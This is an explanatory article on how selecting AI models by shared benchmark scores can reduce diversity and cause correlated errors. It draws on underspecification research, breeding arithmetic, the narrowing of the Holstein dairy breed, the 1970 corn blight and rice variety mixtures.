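# Homogenisation and loss of diversity when AI systems are optimised against shared benchmarks

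## Benchmarks, populations of models and kinds of diversity

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data. One well-known benchmark, MNIST, consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A model has to name the digit in each image, and its score is the share it gets right. The images are split into a training set and a test set, which developers should leave alone until they test the model. Current methods reach about 99.87%, as Freiesleben and Zezulka report in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026), so MNIST can now barely distinguish between good models. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, a standard test has been MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Technology executives recite their company's MMLU score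 to shareholders, according to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, by their benchmark scores or by users' votes. The best-known one based on votes is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers from unnamed models and picks the better one. A model's winrate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Because a model can get a high winrate by meeting weak opponents, Arena converts the votes into chess-style ratings that account for the opponent's strength. In the first week of July 2026 it had 7.15 million votes on 369 text models, according to TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026). Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that every major laboratory uses it and that its paid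 evaluation service brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Arena is not strictly a benchmark, since visitors bring new prompts every day, but developers compete publicly on a single number much as they do with benchmarks.

The ranking of models on a benchmark matters more than their scores. According to the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accuracy figures on image benchmarks rarely carry over from one dataset to another, but the ranking of the models usually does. Rankings on multi-task benchmarks for language models are less stable. Adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models.

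### Decisions that turn on a score

Developers use benchmark scores to make decisions long before they release a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), an unusually full account of how a team built the open language models of the same name, describes a collection of benchmarks for choosing between candidate training data and training methods. The team tested the options on small models, then applied the resulting recipe to one with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Small models do no better than chance on many hard tests, so the team instead measured how well they predicted the text of the correct answer. It also removed benchmarks that were too noisy to support a decision, grouped the rest by ability to improve coding in general rather than performance on one coding test, and left a few benchmarks unused until after release. These are sensible precautions against tuning a model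 to the test, but a data mixture that does badly on the collection still has little chance of reaching the final model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that it let a handful of companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in a single month before the release of its Llama 4 models. They object that this is unfair, because picking the best of many tries inflates a rating. Such selection before release also matters for diversity, because the discarded versions disappear along with whatever they did differently.

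The weight a benchmark score carries depends on who is deciding. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work with benchmarks or had decided against them. Their accounts suggest that, in companies, low scores stop models more often than high scores lead to a release. One interviewee recalled spending late nights looking for a different checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) because the results before a release were disappointing. Another described a very poor score as a "hammer blow" that could end a project. But a good score did not guarantee a launch, and one software developer had never seen anyone launch or cancel a product because of a benchmark.

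Academic publishing is stricter. One interviewee told Hardy and colleagues flatly that a paper that fails to beat the benchmark will not get published. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the same norm as an "iron rule" under which researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best score so far. In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks also influence which questions and methods seem fundable at all. Their position paper relies heavily on historical cases, and whether methods have in fact narrowed is a separate empirical question.

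Customers are the last to see the scores. The TechCentral guide uses public rankings to recommend models for chat, office work and coding, but notes that the ten best chat models are within roughly 30 rating points of one another and that any of them would do for casual use. Differences that small are often due to chance. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and found that in 12 of them, several models shared the leading tier once sampling noise was taken into account. When chance decides the order of near-equal models, choosing by rank need not favour any particular method, but it can still lead many customers to the same model. Most of the product people in the interviews found public benchmarks too far from their own use and ran their own tests. Regulators have also begun to use scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the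 European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help classify which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

### Three levels at which models differ

Diversity is a property of a group, so the relevant unit is the model population, the set of models available or in use at one time. The 369 models on Arena in July 2026 were one population. The models that a country's banks use to screen loan applications are another, and the two could differ greatly in diversity.

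Models in a population can differ at three levels. The broadest is the research approach, the basic idea of how to get a machine to do the task. A program that follows logical rules written by experts and a neural network that learns from examples belong to different approaches. The second level is construction, which covers the model's architecture (how it arranges its computations), its training data and its training procedure. The third is behaviour, meaning the answers a model gives and the errors it makes. Writers do not always distinguish these levels. For example, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, puts the convergence of outputs, processes and architectures under a single heading.

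A small experiment shows why different kinds of diversity need to be distinguished. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. Fifteen were small neural networks, and two were logistic regressions, which use a weighted sum of a person's characteristics. All 57 shared a research approach, because they learned from the same labelled examples, but they belonged to three families that differed in construction.

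The researchers trained only two logistic regressions because changing the settings made no difference to the resulting predictor. For the forests and the networks, they trained five copies of every design from different random starting points, because chance in training is enough to make copies of one design differ. So even a complete list of architectures and datasets is not enough to establish how alike a group of models will be in use.

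Two models can have the same average score while one is better at mathematics and the other at writing code, so Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, treat a model's overall performance separately from its profile of strengths. Models with the same score can also differ within a single task. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points to research on equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions about the same person. Researchers use the term underspecification when many different models reach the same test score but behave differently elsewhere.

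### Homogenisation and monoculture

Homogenisation is a decrease over time in the differences between members of a population. It can happen at any of the three levels. Showing it requires data from at least two points in time, because models that are very similar at one point may have been even more similar five years earlier.

Monoculture, a term from farming, is a state in which many users depend on the same or nearly the same component, variety or model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, formalised it for the case in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, and Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended it to systems that only share components such as training data. Jo and colleagues use the term for models whose outputs agree more than they should. It helps to keep the word for dependence, because dependence and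 resemblance can each occur without the other. If every hospital in a country buys the top model from a varied field, the country has a monoculture although the field is as diverse as before. A population of models can also lose half its variety and still offer users real alternatives.

The agricultural comparison is emotive, and Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against concluding from a quick analogy with crops that algorithmic monoculture must be bad. They compare it with polyculture, in which different decisions come from different algorithms, and hold that the choice between the two has to be argued on its merits.

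### Why accurate models agree

Some similarity between models is a result of their answering correctly. If two models each answer 95 questions out of 100 correctly, they must both be right on at least 90, however differently they work inside. Two models that each answer 60 correctly can differ much more. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on about 36 questions, both will be wrong on about 16, and only one will be right on the other 48. As models improve, then, their answers converge on any test with a single correct answer per question, and this convergence is not a cause for alarm.

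When a task has no single correct answer, sameness may itself be a loss, as when several models write much the same short story or give the same advice on a question that divides reasonable people. Jo and colleagues mention creative work and the plurality of human norms among the reasons for wanting variety.

On factual tasks, the main thing to compare is errors. A failure mode is a kind of input or situation on which a system goes wrong in a characteristic way. A digit reader might, for example, read every seven with a crossbar as a four. Two systems have correlated errors when they fail on the same inputs more often than a stated baseline predicts. A baseline is needed because some overlap arises by chance, like the 16 shared misses in the example. Researchers call the assumed pattern of agreement between independent systems a null model, and they disagree about what it should include.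 The hardest decision is whether to include item difficulty, which is how likely a typical system is to fail on a given question. Almost any reader will misread a badly smudged digit, so two readers that both fail on smudges will share more errors than their accuracy alone predicts, even if they have nothing else in common.

Someone who uses one reader to check the other will miss the errors on both the smudged digit and the crossed seven, whatever the reason for the overlap. Joint failure means that all the systems someone relies on fail on the same input, so it includes both cases. The remedy does depend on the reason, though. A more varied set of readers might have included one that read the seven correctly, but it probably wouldn't have helped with the smudge. It also matters whether the systems fail in the same way. If one reads the smudge as a four and the other as a nine, the user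 can see that they disagree and look again.

### From a shared score to a shared failure

The worry about benchmarks rests on a chain of four claims. First, developers, publishers and buyers keep what ranks high on a shared score and drop the rest. Second, this selection narrows the range of methods in use. Third, models that come from a narrow range of methods make correlated errors. Fourth, correlated errors cause models to fail together. Any of these claims can be true while another is false, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the next.

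The interviews by Hardy and colleagues show that shared benchmark scores do not always determine which model a firm chooses. A firm that chooses a model by trying it on its own documents is not selecting on the shared score, and firms with different documents may well choose different models.

Where selection operates, it leaves methods varied if several of them reach the same score. Raman and colleagues model competition on a leaderboard as a game in which each developer invests to raise its winrate. Developers with different comparative strengths can go on specialising in this game. But Raman and colleagues also construct a case in which two developers with very different ways of turning investment into ability end up with almost the same profile of strengths, so models can behave similarly without being built similarly. Methods can also converge for reasons that have little to do with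 benchmarks. Developers draw on much the same web text, and some use distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

Bommasani calls a version of the third link the component-sharing hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, decision-makers who share training data or models will produce more similar outcomes. This is plausible but still needs testing, because the income predictors show that copies of one design can differ by chance and that different settings can produce the same predictor.

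The harm from correlated errors depends on who relies on which models. Someone who consults only one model is unaffected by whether its rivals make the same errors. A laboratory that pays for two models so that one can check the other gets a less useful check. A job applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's model can apply elsewhere, but she will be rejected everywhere if every employer's model makes the same mistake. Bommasani uses the term "outcome homogenisation" for the extent to which the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture makes such wholesale exclusion more likely. Raghavan's earlier paper with Kleinberg raised the concern that, even without joint failures, the overall quality of decisions can fall when many decision-makers adopt one algorithm, even if that algorithm is the more accurate choice for each of them alone.

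## What selection on one score removes from a population

Animal breeders have long calculated how much variety they lose by breeding only from their best animals. The same arithmetic works for any population ranked on a number, so it can be used to test the claim that selecting models on a shared score narrows the range of methods in use. Selection by itself removes little apart from differences in the score, but much more variety disappears when each new round starts from copies of a few winners.

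### Keeping the top tenth

In truncation selection, a breeder ranks all candidates on one measurement and keeps those above a cut-off. Suppose the scores of a large group of models follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Their variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Let x be the cut-off and i the mean score of the models kept, both in standard deviations above the original mean. According to Dekkers, in *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance*, a set of lecture notes on breeding, selection then removes a share k of the variance in scores, where

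k = i(i − x).

If another trait has correlation r with the score, a share 1 − r²k of its variance remains after selection, where k is the share of the score's own variance that selection removes. The score accounts for a share r² of the trait's variance, and selection shrinks only that part.

When the top 10% survive, x is 1.28 and i is 1.755, which makes k about 0.83. Only 17% of the variance in scores is left. A trait with a correlation of 0.5 to the score retains 79% of its variance, and an unrelated trait retains all of it. Other cut-offs give similar results:

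| Share of models kept | k | Variance left in the score | Trait with r = 0.9 | Trait with r = 0.5 | Unrelated trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.64 | 36% | 48% | 84% | 100% |
| Top 10% | 0.83 | 17% | 33% | 79% | 100% |
| Top 5% | 0.86 | 14% | 30% | 78% | 100% |
| Top 1% | 0.90 | 10% | 27% | 77% | 100% |

However few models survive, a trait that has a correlation of 0.5 with the score loses less than a quarter of its variance in one round, because k is always below 1.

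Selection does, however, shift the mean of a correlated trait by r times i, which is 0.88 standard deviations when r = 0.5 and the top 10% are kept. A habit that helps on the benchmark therefore becomes more common among the survivors, even if they still vary a good deal in how strongly they show it.

### Copying the winners

These figures assume that many models survive. When only a few do, Dekkers multiplies the remaining variance by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of survivors, because a few individuals cannot represent all the variety in the pool they came from. With five survivors, even a trait unrelated to the score loses a fifth of its variance on average. The loss compounds if developers fill each new pool with copies of the last five survivors and select five again.

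Population geneticists call such chance losses genetic drift. The lecture notes *Genetic Drift* (2023) derive the size of these losses from a simple model in which each member of a new generation copies a random member of the previous one. Diversity here is the probability that two randomly drawn members carry different variants of a trait. If N winners contribute equally to the next pool, two draws come from the same winner, and therefore match, with probability 1/N. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two draws from the previous pool. Expected diversity therefore falls by a fraction 1/N each round. After ten rounds, about 11% of the original diversity is left if N = 5 (0.8 to the tenth power), and 82% if N = 50.

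No variant has an advantage in this calculation. If one lineage really is better and its copies take three of the five places, diversity falls faster.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) describes a method that copies in much this way while training a group of networks side by side. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) explains that the method periodically replaces a low-scoring network's learned parameters and training settings with those of a better network, then alters the copied settings. In the standard version, copies of the top performers replace a quarter of the group at each step. In the 2017 experiments, groups of ten or fewer gave more erratic and sometimes worse results, which the researchers attributed to a lack of diversity. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) offers a similar explanation, that networks do not last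 long enough to get past a poor solution.

The problem persists with language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), a group of 16 reached higher accuracy than a group of 8 and tried roughly 1.8 times as many configurations. This compares only two runs, but it fits the earlier results.

New variants can stop the decline in diversity. Suppose each round has five winners and each copy has a 10% chance of acquiring an entirely new variant. The formula in *Genetic Drift* then gives a long-run diversity of about 0.54, meaning that two random draws differ 54% of the time. Without new variants, diversity falls to zero. The number of winners therefore matters less if developers keep changing what they copy, provided they change the traits in question and do not all make the same change.

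### How an unscored flaw spreads

Suppose 2% of a large pool of digit readers misread every seven with a crossbar, and the benchmark contains no such sevens. Selection on the score leaves the flaw at 2% on average, because the flaw is unrelated to the score. But if the next pool is copied equally from five winners, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them has the flaw, in which case at least a fifth of the next pool will have it too.

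If the copying continues without new variation, every reader eventually descends from one ancestor. *Genetic Drift* shows that a neutral variant's probability of spreading to the whole population equals its original frequency. The flaw therefore has a 2% chance of spreading to every reader and a 98% chance of dying out.

The average reader is no worse than before, but readers are now more likely to fail together. In the original pool, two readers chosen at random both had the flaw 0.04% of the time. After enough rounds of copying, both have it 2% of the time, and consulting a third or fourth reader does not lower that risk. With a hundred independent flaws of this kind, each of the original readers had about two of its own. After the copying, all the readers have the same flaws, again about two on average.

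A flaw is much more likely to spread if it sits in a model with a real advantage. Biologists call this hitchhiking. *High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations* (Payen, Sunshine and colleagues, 2016) describes how a useless or even harmful mutation can reach high frequency because it shares a genome with a beneficial one. *How does adaptation sweep through the genome?* explains that in organisms that do not exchange genes, the whole genome is inherited together, and in the classical account a winning clone replaces its rivals as a unit. Copying all of a network's parameters likewise spreads its flaws along with its advantages.

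Yeast experiments show that this happens but are less clear on how to prevent it. In *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011) followed a defect that raises the mutation rate. It spread in every asexual population with two sets of chromosomes, and in some it had nearly taken over after 150 generations. It declined in the matching sexual populations, as expected if mixing genes separates a flaw from the beneficial mutations it spreads with. But it also declined in asexual yeast with a single set of chromosomes, and the researchers concluded that the harm done by the defect was enough to explain the decline.

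Hitchhiking mutations may also be mostly harmless. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* discusses work in which Buskirk and colleagues tested 116 mutations from asexual yeast. About 80% were neutral, and only one reduced fitness by more than 1%. Another experiment found that asexual lines ended up significantly less fit than sexual ones. The two results are compatible if most of the mutations do harm that is too small to detect individually but adds up.

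This reassurance doesn't apply well to benchmarks. Any defect that slows a yeast cell's growth leaves it with fewer offspring, so a serious one has trouble spreading. But a model loses no points for a defect the benchmark doesn't test, however serious it is.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The argument that high scorers will still vary widely rests on underspecification. In the best-known demonstration, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on the labelled photographs in ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. Their accuracy was nearly identical, at 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points.

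The researchers then tested the copies on heavily pixelated versions of the images. Average accuracy dropped to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, around twenty times its previous value. Some other distortions produced far less spread. The correlations between a copy's ordinary score and its accuracy on distorted images were indistinguishable from zero. This means r in the breeding formula was close to zero, so choosing the copies with the best ImageNet scores would have left nearly all this variation in place.

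Two of the copies also gave different labels to 16% of the standard test images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51%, compared with 24.5% for the same kinds of object in ImageNet.

The same figures show that the copies mostly failed on the same images. Each was wrong on about 24% of the standard images, and any two disagreed on only 16%. Since their error rates were about equal, each can have been wrong alone on at most half of those, or 8%, so both were wrong on at least 16%. When one copy failed, a second therefore failed at least two thirds of the time, compared with 24% if their errors had been independent. The same calculation for BiT, a stronger classifier of which the team trained 30 versions, gives at least 77%, compared with 14%. All the BiT versions started from one pretrained network, which may account for part of the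 overlap, and in both cases some of it must come from certain images being harder than others. Still, changing the seed gives much less protection against joint failure than you would expect from the disagreement rates.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the flaw improves the score. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors drew around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the test images, so the highest-scoring model had to use it. Selection spreads such a flaw without any copying. Underspecification accounts for flaws that don't affect the score, and these can differ from model to model.

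Equally accurate models can make conflicting predictions for the same case, which is called predictive multiplicity. Statisticians have discussed the broader phenomenon since at least 1989, according to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026). The Rashomon set is the collection of these equally accurate models, named after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. The conflicts are most pronounced near the line between acceptance and rejection, and they disproportionately affect people from minority groups. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that they are so common because, as long as a model makes any errors, another model could in principle make the same number of errors about different people.

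*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) measured how often equally accurate networks disagree. The team trained 1,500 networks on medical images, 50 for each combination of dataset and design. Within each group of 50, only the random starting values of the last layer differed. In the main set of 1,000, all but two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their group. Yet the share of images whose diagnosis depended on the choice of network ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. Networks that did well on the data used for choosing between them often did worse on the final test, so picking the top scorer was effectively a random choice.

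There were also images that every network in a group got wrong. The networks disagreed less as accuracy improved. On the breast ultrasounds, a larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement hardly changed.

Language models show a similar mixture. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, with ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. Models of the same size had similar accuracy, apart from two unstable runs, but their agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was about halfway between chance and perfect. The largest models had just 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald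 and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models grow more alike again late in training, while the smallest never do. The variety that random seeds produce in small models may therefore be a poor guide to the variety among today's large models.

Shared pretraining limits variety further. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined human-like reasoning biases in language models with the same pretraining, each finetuned with one of three seeds. The strength of a bias varied between seeds, but the averages across seeds correlated strongly with the original model's biases.

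Rerunning the training cannot help when the shared data lack the necessary information. *Monoculture Robust Learning* separates errors that depend on the seed from errors that depend on the sample of data. If a group makes up one in a thousand applicants, a random training set of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may then reject the group's qualified members. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, likewise point to structural biases that make all the equally good models rate certain qualified people as risky. Different models can reach the same score, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that ordinary training often fails to produce this variety unless someone deliberately seeks it.

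### Where AI development departs from the model

The breeding formulas assume normally distributed traits, linear relationships and selection by a single cut-off on one score. The drift calculation also assumes that variants arise and survive at random. AI development departs from these assumptions in several ways, not all of which favour diversity.

Developers, unlike breeders, can design the changes they want. A team that discovers its model has trouble with crossed sevens can collect examples and retrain, whereas a breeder has to wait for a suitable animal. Developers can therefore fix a copied flaw once somebody finds it. They can also introduce differences on purpose, and some search methods reward novelty for its own sake. But deliberate design can produce uniformity faster than inheritance does, because every laboratory can adopt the same published improvement within months, whatever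 model it started from.

Developers also use many scores. Suppose they rank models on the average of ten equally weighted, uncorrelated tests and keep the top 10%. Each test has an r² of only 0.1 with the average, so 92% of the variance in each test remains. The selected models also tend to be uneven, because a model that is weak on one test needs to be strong on another to be selected. Dekkers describes the same effect in animals selected on the combined value of two genes. An average of many tests therefore leaves room for specialists, but much of this benefit disappears if the tests are closely correlated, because their average then behaves like a single score.

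Finally, developers can borrow from systems that were not selected. Animal breeding shows how much difference this can make. In an example by Dekkers, five generations of breeding from the top 5% reduce the genetic variance of a trait from 100 to 73. When selection stops, the variance rises to 87 in one generation and 99 after five, while the animals keep their improved average. Bulmer (1974), in *Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability*, explains that such losses are temporary because selection favours certain combinations of genes, which mating then breaks up. The variance can recover only if the genes are still in the population. If breeding from a few parents eliminates a variant, mating cannot bring it back, and cattle breeders track this kind of loss as inbreeding.

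Research ideas can survive in a similar way. Lotfi and colleagues recall that researchers turned away from neural networks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when support vector machines, a rival method, looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time. Because the ideas had stayed in circulation, neural networks were able to return, and did, once better hardware, more data and improved training methods were available.

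## Crops and livestock bred from narrow stock

Dairy cattle are the closest biological parallel to AI models ranked on a shared benchmark. American breeders choose bulls largely by lifetime Net Merit, an index that combines many traits into a single dollar figure. Scientific American's *From Two Bulls, Nine Million Dairy Cows* describes it as the average extra amount a farmer can expect to earn by choosing one bull over another. The database behind the index holds more than 100 million lactation records and receives data from 36 countries, according to *The role of a national evaluation system in promoting dairy sustainability*. Artificial insemination lets breeders almost anywhere use the same top bulls.

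Small differences in rank can decide which bulls breeders use. In Dairy Herd Management's *Holstein Inbreeding Reaching Moderate to High Levels*, the geneticist Chad Dechow says breeders find it hard to accept a good bull whose Net Merit is $50 lower. In Canada, the 20 most-used Holstein bulls fathered about 23% of the calves registered in 2025, according to The Bullvine, a trade publication. On average these bulls are in the 96th percentile on the country's main index but only the 31st for fertility, so bulls that rank highly on a combined index can share a weakness.

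### How narrow the Holstein breed has become

*A limited number of Y chromosome lineages* (Yue et al., 2015) traced the male ancestry of 62,897 North American Holstein bulls and found that every bull now used there for artificial insemination descends, father to son, from one of two animals born in 1880. In the 2010s, 49% of bulls traced back to a 1960s bull called Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief and 51% to another called Round Oak Rag Apple Elevation. A third line had shrunk to 0.16%. Hoard's Dairyman's *Three “young” bulls* attributes that decline mainly to two lethal genetic conditions, which led breeding companies to cull many of the line's males, so removing a known flaw can also narrow a population.

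These figures overstate how narrow the breed is because they follow only the Y chromosome, and bulls also pass on genes through their daughters. Chief accounts for almost half of the male lines but only about 14% of the breed's genes, as estimated in *Identification of a nonsense mutation in APAF1* (Adams, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2016).

A better measure is effective population size, the number of animals in an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one. In *Effect of genomic selection on rate of inbreeding and coancestry*, Makanjuola, Miglior and colleagues (2020) used data on 205,755 North American Holsteins born between 1990 and 2018 to estimate an effective size of 43 to 66, for a breed with millions of cows. Inbreeding here means the share of a calf's genes inherited as identical copies from both parents, relative to a base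 year. It rises by about 1/(2N) per generation when the effective size is N.

Since about 2009, North American breeders have used genomic selection, ranking young bulls by their DNA before they have daughters to judge them by. Makanjuola and colleagues found that inbreeding rose by 1.19% to 2.06% per generation in the decade of genomic selection, compared with 0.75% to 1.16% over the whole 29 years. By the formula above, the rates for that decade correspond to an effective size of only 24 to 42.

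Generations have also become shorter, which makes the annual increase in inbreeding steeper still. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that the average age of a bull when his offspring are born fell from six years to three. In Canada, the increase went from 0.08 percentage points a year in 2000–2010 to 0.23 in 2010–2018, according to a second paper by Makanjuola et al. (2020). Average inbreeding reached 9.99% among Canadian Holstein heifers born in 2024, according to The Bullvine. Genetic gains in Net Merit sped up over the same period, and dairy experts still disagree about whether inbreeding is now too high.

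Genomic selection, which ranks animals by their DNA, does not narrow a breed in every respect. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* reports that in France the number of offspring per bull became less unequal under genomic selection, though only slightly in Holsteins. Dutch and Flemish breeders brought inbreeding down for a while around 2000. They had just started to limit the contribution of related animals and changed their breeding goal at about the same time, so either change could explain the fall. *Opportunities of Genomics for the Use of Semen Cryo-Conserved in Gene Banks* adds that inbreeding rose sharply again after genomic selection arrived, by 1.8% to 2.8% per generation.

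Some of the lost variety is still in storage. Dechow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstitution and modernization of lost Holstein male lineages*, found semen from two lost male lines in a government gene bank in Colorado.

### The bull Chief and a lethal mutation

Chief, born in 1962, had more than 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and 2 million recorded great-granddaughters. He carried one broken copy of APAF1, a gene that embryos need so that unwanted cells self-destruct. The mutation cuts off more than half of the protein the gene encodes. Cattle with one broken copy develop normally, but a calf that inherits two dies in the womb, usually between 60 and 200 days into the pregnancy.

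A fertility score would hardly have shown that Chief carried the mutation. A carrier bull loses no calves to it when his mates are not carriers. If 8% of the cows are carriers, he loses about 2% of his calves, because a quarter of the calves from two carriers inherit both broken copies. The mutation began to do serious damage only when Chief's descendants were so common that breeders were mating them with one another.

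Geneticists found the flaw in 2011 by noticing that no animals had two copies of a certain stretch of Chief's chromosome 5. The stretch was fairly common in the breed, and from the actual matings they expected 23 such animals in a group of 58,453, but they found none, even among more than 78,000. Adams and colleagues then sequenced the DNA of Chief and his sons and identified the mutation. In later commercial tests of 246,773 Holsteins, 5,299 animals had one copy and none had two.

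They estimated the damage by assuming that 4.5% of parents were carriers and that each carrier passed the mutation on half the time. About one pregnancy in 2,000 would then fail, or 15,000 a year among the world's 30 million Holstein cows. Over 35 years, that would be 525,000 lost calves, which at $800 each would cost about $420 million.

The constant carrier frequency of 4.5% is a simplification. In the United States, more than 8% of Holsteins were carriers in the 1980s and 1990s, compared with about 3% in 2010 and 2% in 2015. Losses depend on the square of this frequency because both parents must be carriers, so one pregnancy in 625 fails at 8% and one in 10,000 at 2%.

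Adams and colleagues also estimated that Chief's genes produced $30 billion worth of extra milk. This overstates the benefit of relying on Chief, because they compared him with an average bull of 1962 and did not subtract the cost of feed. Without him, breeders would have used the next-best bulls and got much of the same gain. But the lost calves cost only 1.4% of the $30 billion, so Chief needed only a small advantage over those bulls to be worth using. The DNA test now lets breeders keep his useful genes while avoiding the mutation.

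### The corn blight of 1970

Chief's mutation was unrelated to his milk genes, but the flaw in the American corn crop of 1970 came from the trait that seed companies wanted.

Companies make hybrid corn seed by crossing two inbred lines. Each corn plant has both male and female flowers, so the companies have to keep the mother plants from pollinating themselves. They used to pay workers to pull off their tassels, which produce the pollen. Plants with Texas cytoplasm, or cms-T, made most of this work unnecessary because they produce no fertile pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and corn inherits it from the mother plant.

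By 1970, up to 90% of American corn carried the cms-T cytoplasm, according to Sidik's *Next pandemic could strike crops not people*. That spring, the University of Illinois researcher Art Hooker pointed out that the hybrids came from many inbred lines but that most of the seed had the same cytoplasm, as AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* recounts. Anyone who compared only nuclear genes would have missed the shared cytoplasm.

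Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had long been a minor problem before a new strain, race T, appeared. According to *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, race T produces a toxin that the older race O does not. Plants with cms-T make an unusual protein, URF13, in their mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* links this one protein to both the lack of pollen and sensitivity to the toxin. When certain molecules bind to URF13, it forms pores in the mitochondrial membrane and the cell dies, according to *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility*.

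Breeders therefore couldn't keep the benefit of URF13 while selecting against the weakness. Similarly, the skin-cancer classifier in D'Amour and colleagues' example could not have kept its score without using surgical ink as a cue.

There had been warnings. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that researchers found the new race in the Philippines in 1961 and that it reached the Corn Belt in 1969. In Wisconsin, Deane Arny and a colleague planted pairs of inbred lines that differed genetically only in their cytoplasm. The plants with cms-T were susceptible to yellow leaf blight, which a different fungus causes, and the others resisted it. *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025) presents this trial as the first sign of what was coming. But Don Duvick, the chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, told Minnesota Public Radio for *Crop seeds,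 part 1* (1984) that breeders had not known about the weakness when they adopted the cytoplasm. Yield trials could not have revealed this weakness in fields that race T had not reached.

By Bruns's figures, the epidemic destroyed about 15% of the national crop, worth $1 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) puts the loss at 16%, or about $8 billion in today's money. Both percentages are far below the share of corn that was susceptible. County data in Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) help explain the gap. Yields collapsed in the southeast but were normal or good in the northern and western Corn Belt. A shared weakness leads to joint failure only where something triggers it, and in 1970 the fungus also needed warm, wet weather.

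Balint-Kurti and Pataky see the blight as unusually bad luck with a useful technology, and reject the usual account that breeders blundered by ignoring the dangers of uniformity. They point out that the epidemic lasted a single year. Pataky separately traces the crop's near-uniform susceptibility to a series of technological changes, each of which solved a particular production problem. This is a fair defence of any one company's decision, but the loss was national because nearly every company had made the same one. If half of them had kept pulling tassels, the fungus would have had far fewer plants to infect.

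### What happens when farmers mix varieties

Field trials are better evidence than famous disasters, because histories rarely cover the uniform crops that stayed healthy. The best-known trial began in 1998 in Yunnan, China, where Youyong Zhu and colleagues worked with farmers to control rice blast, another fungal disease. According to United Nations University, farmers there were losing 32% of their glutinous rice, a valuable but susceptible crop, to blast.

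In the trial, farmers planted rows of tall glutinous rice among rows of a shorter, resistant hybrid. Rice Today, the International Rice Research Institute's magazine, reports that compared with glutinous rice grown alone, blast was 94% less severe and the glutinous variety yielded 89% more. Farmers had stopped using fungicide by the end of the second year. The mixtures covered 3,300 hectares in 1999 and more than 200,000 in 2002, according to Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Feet of clay*.

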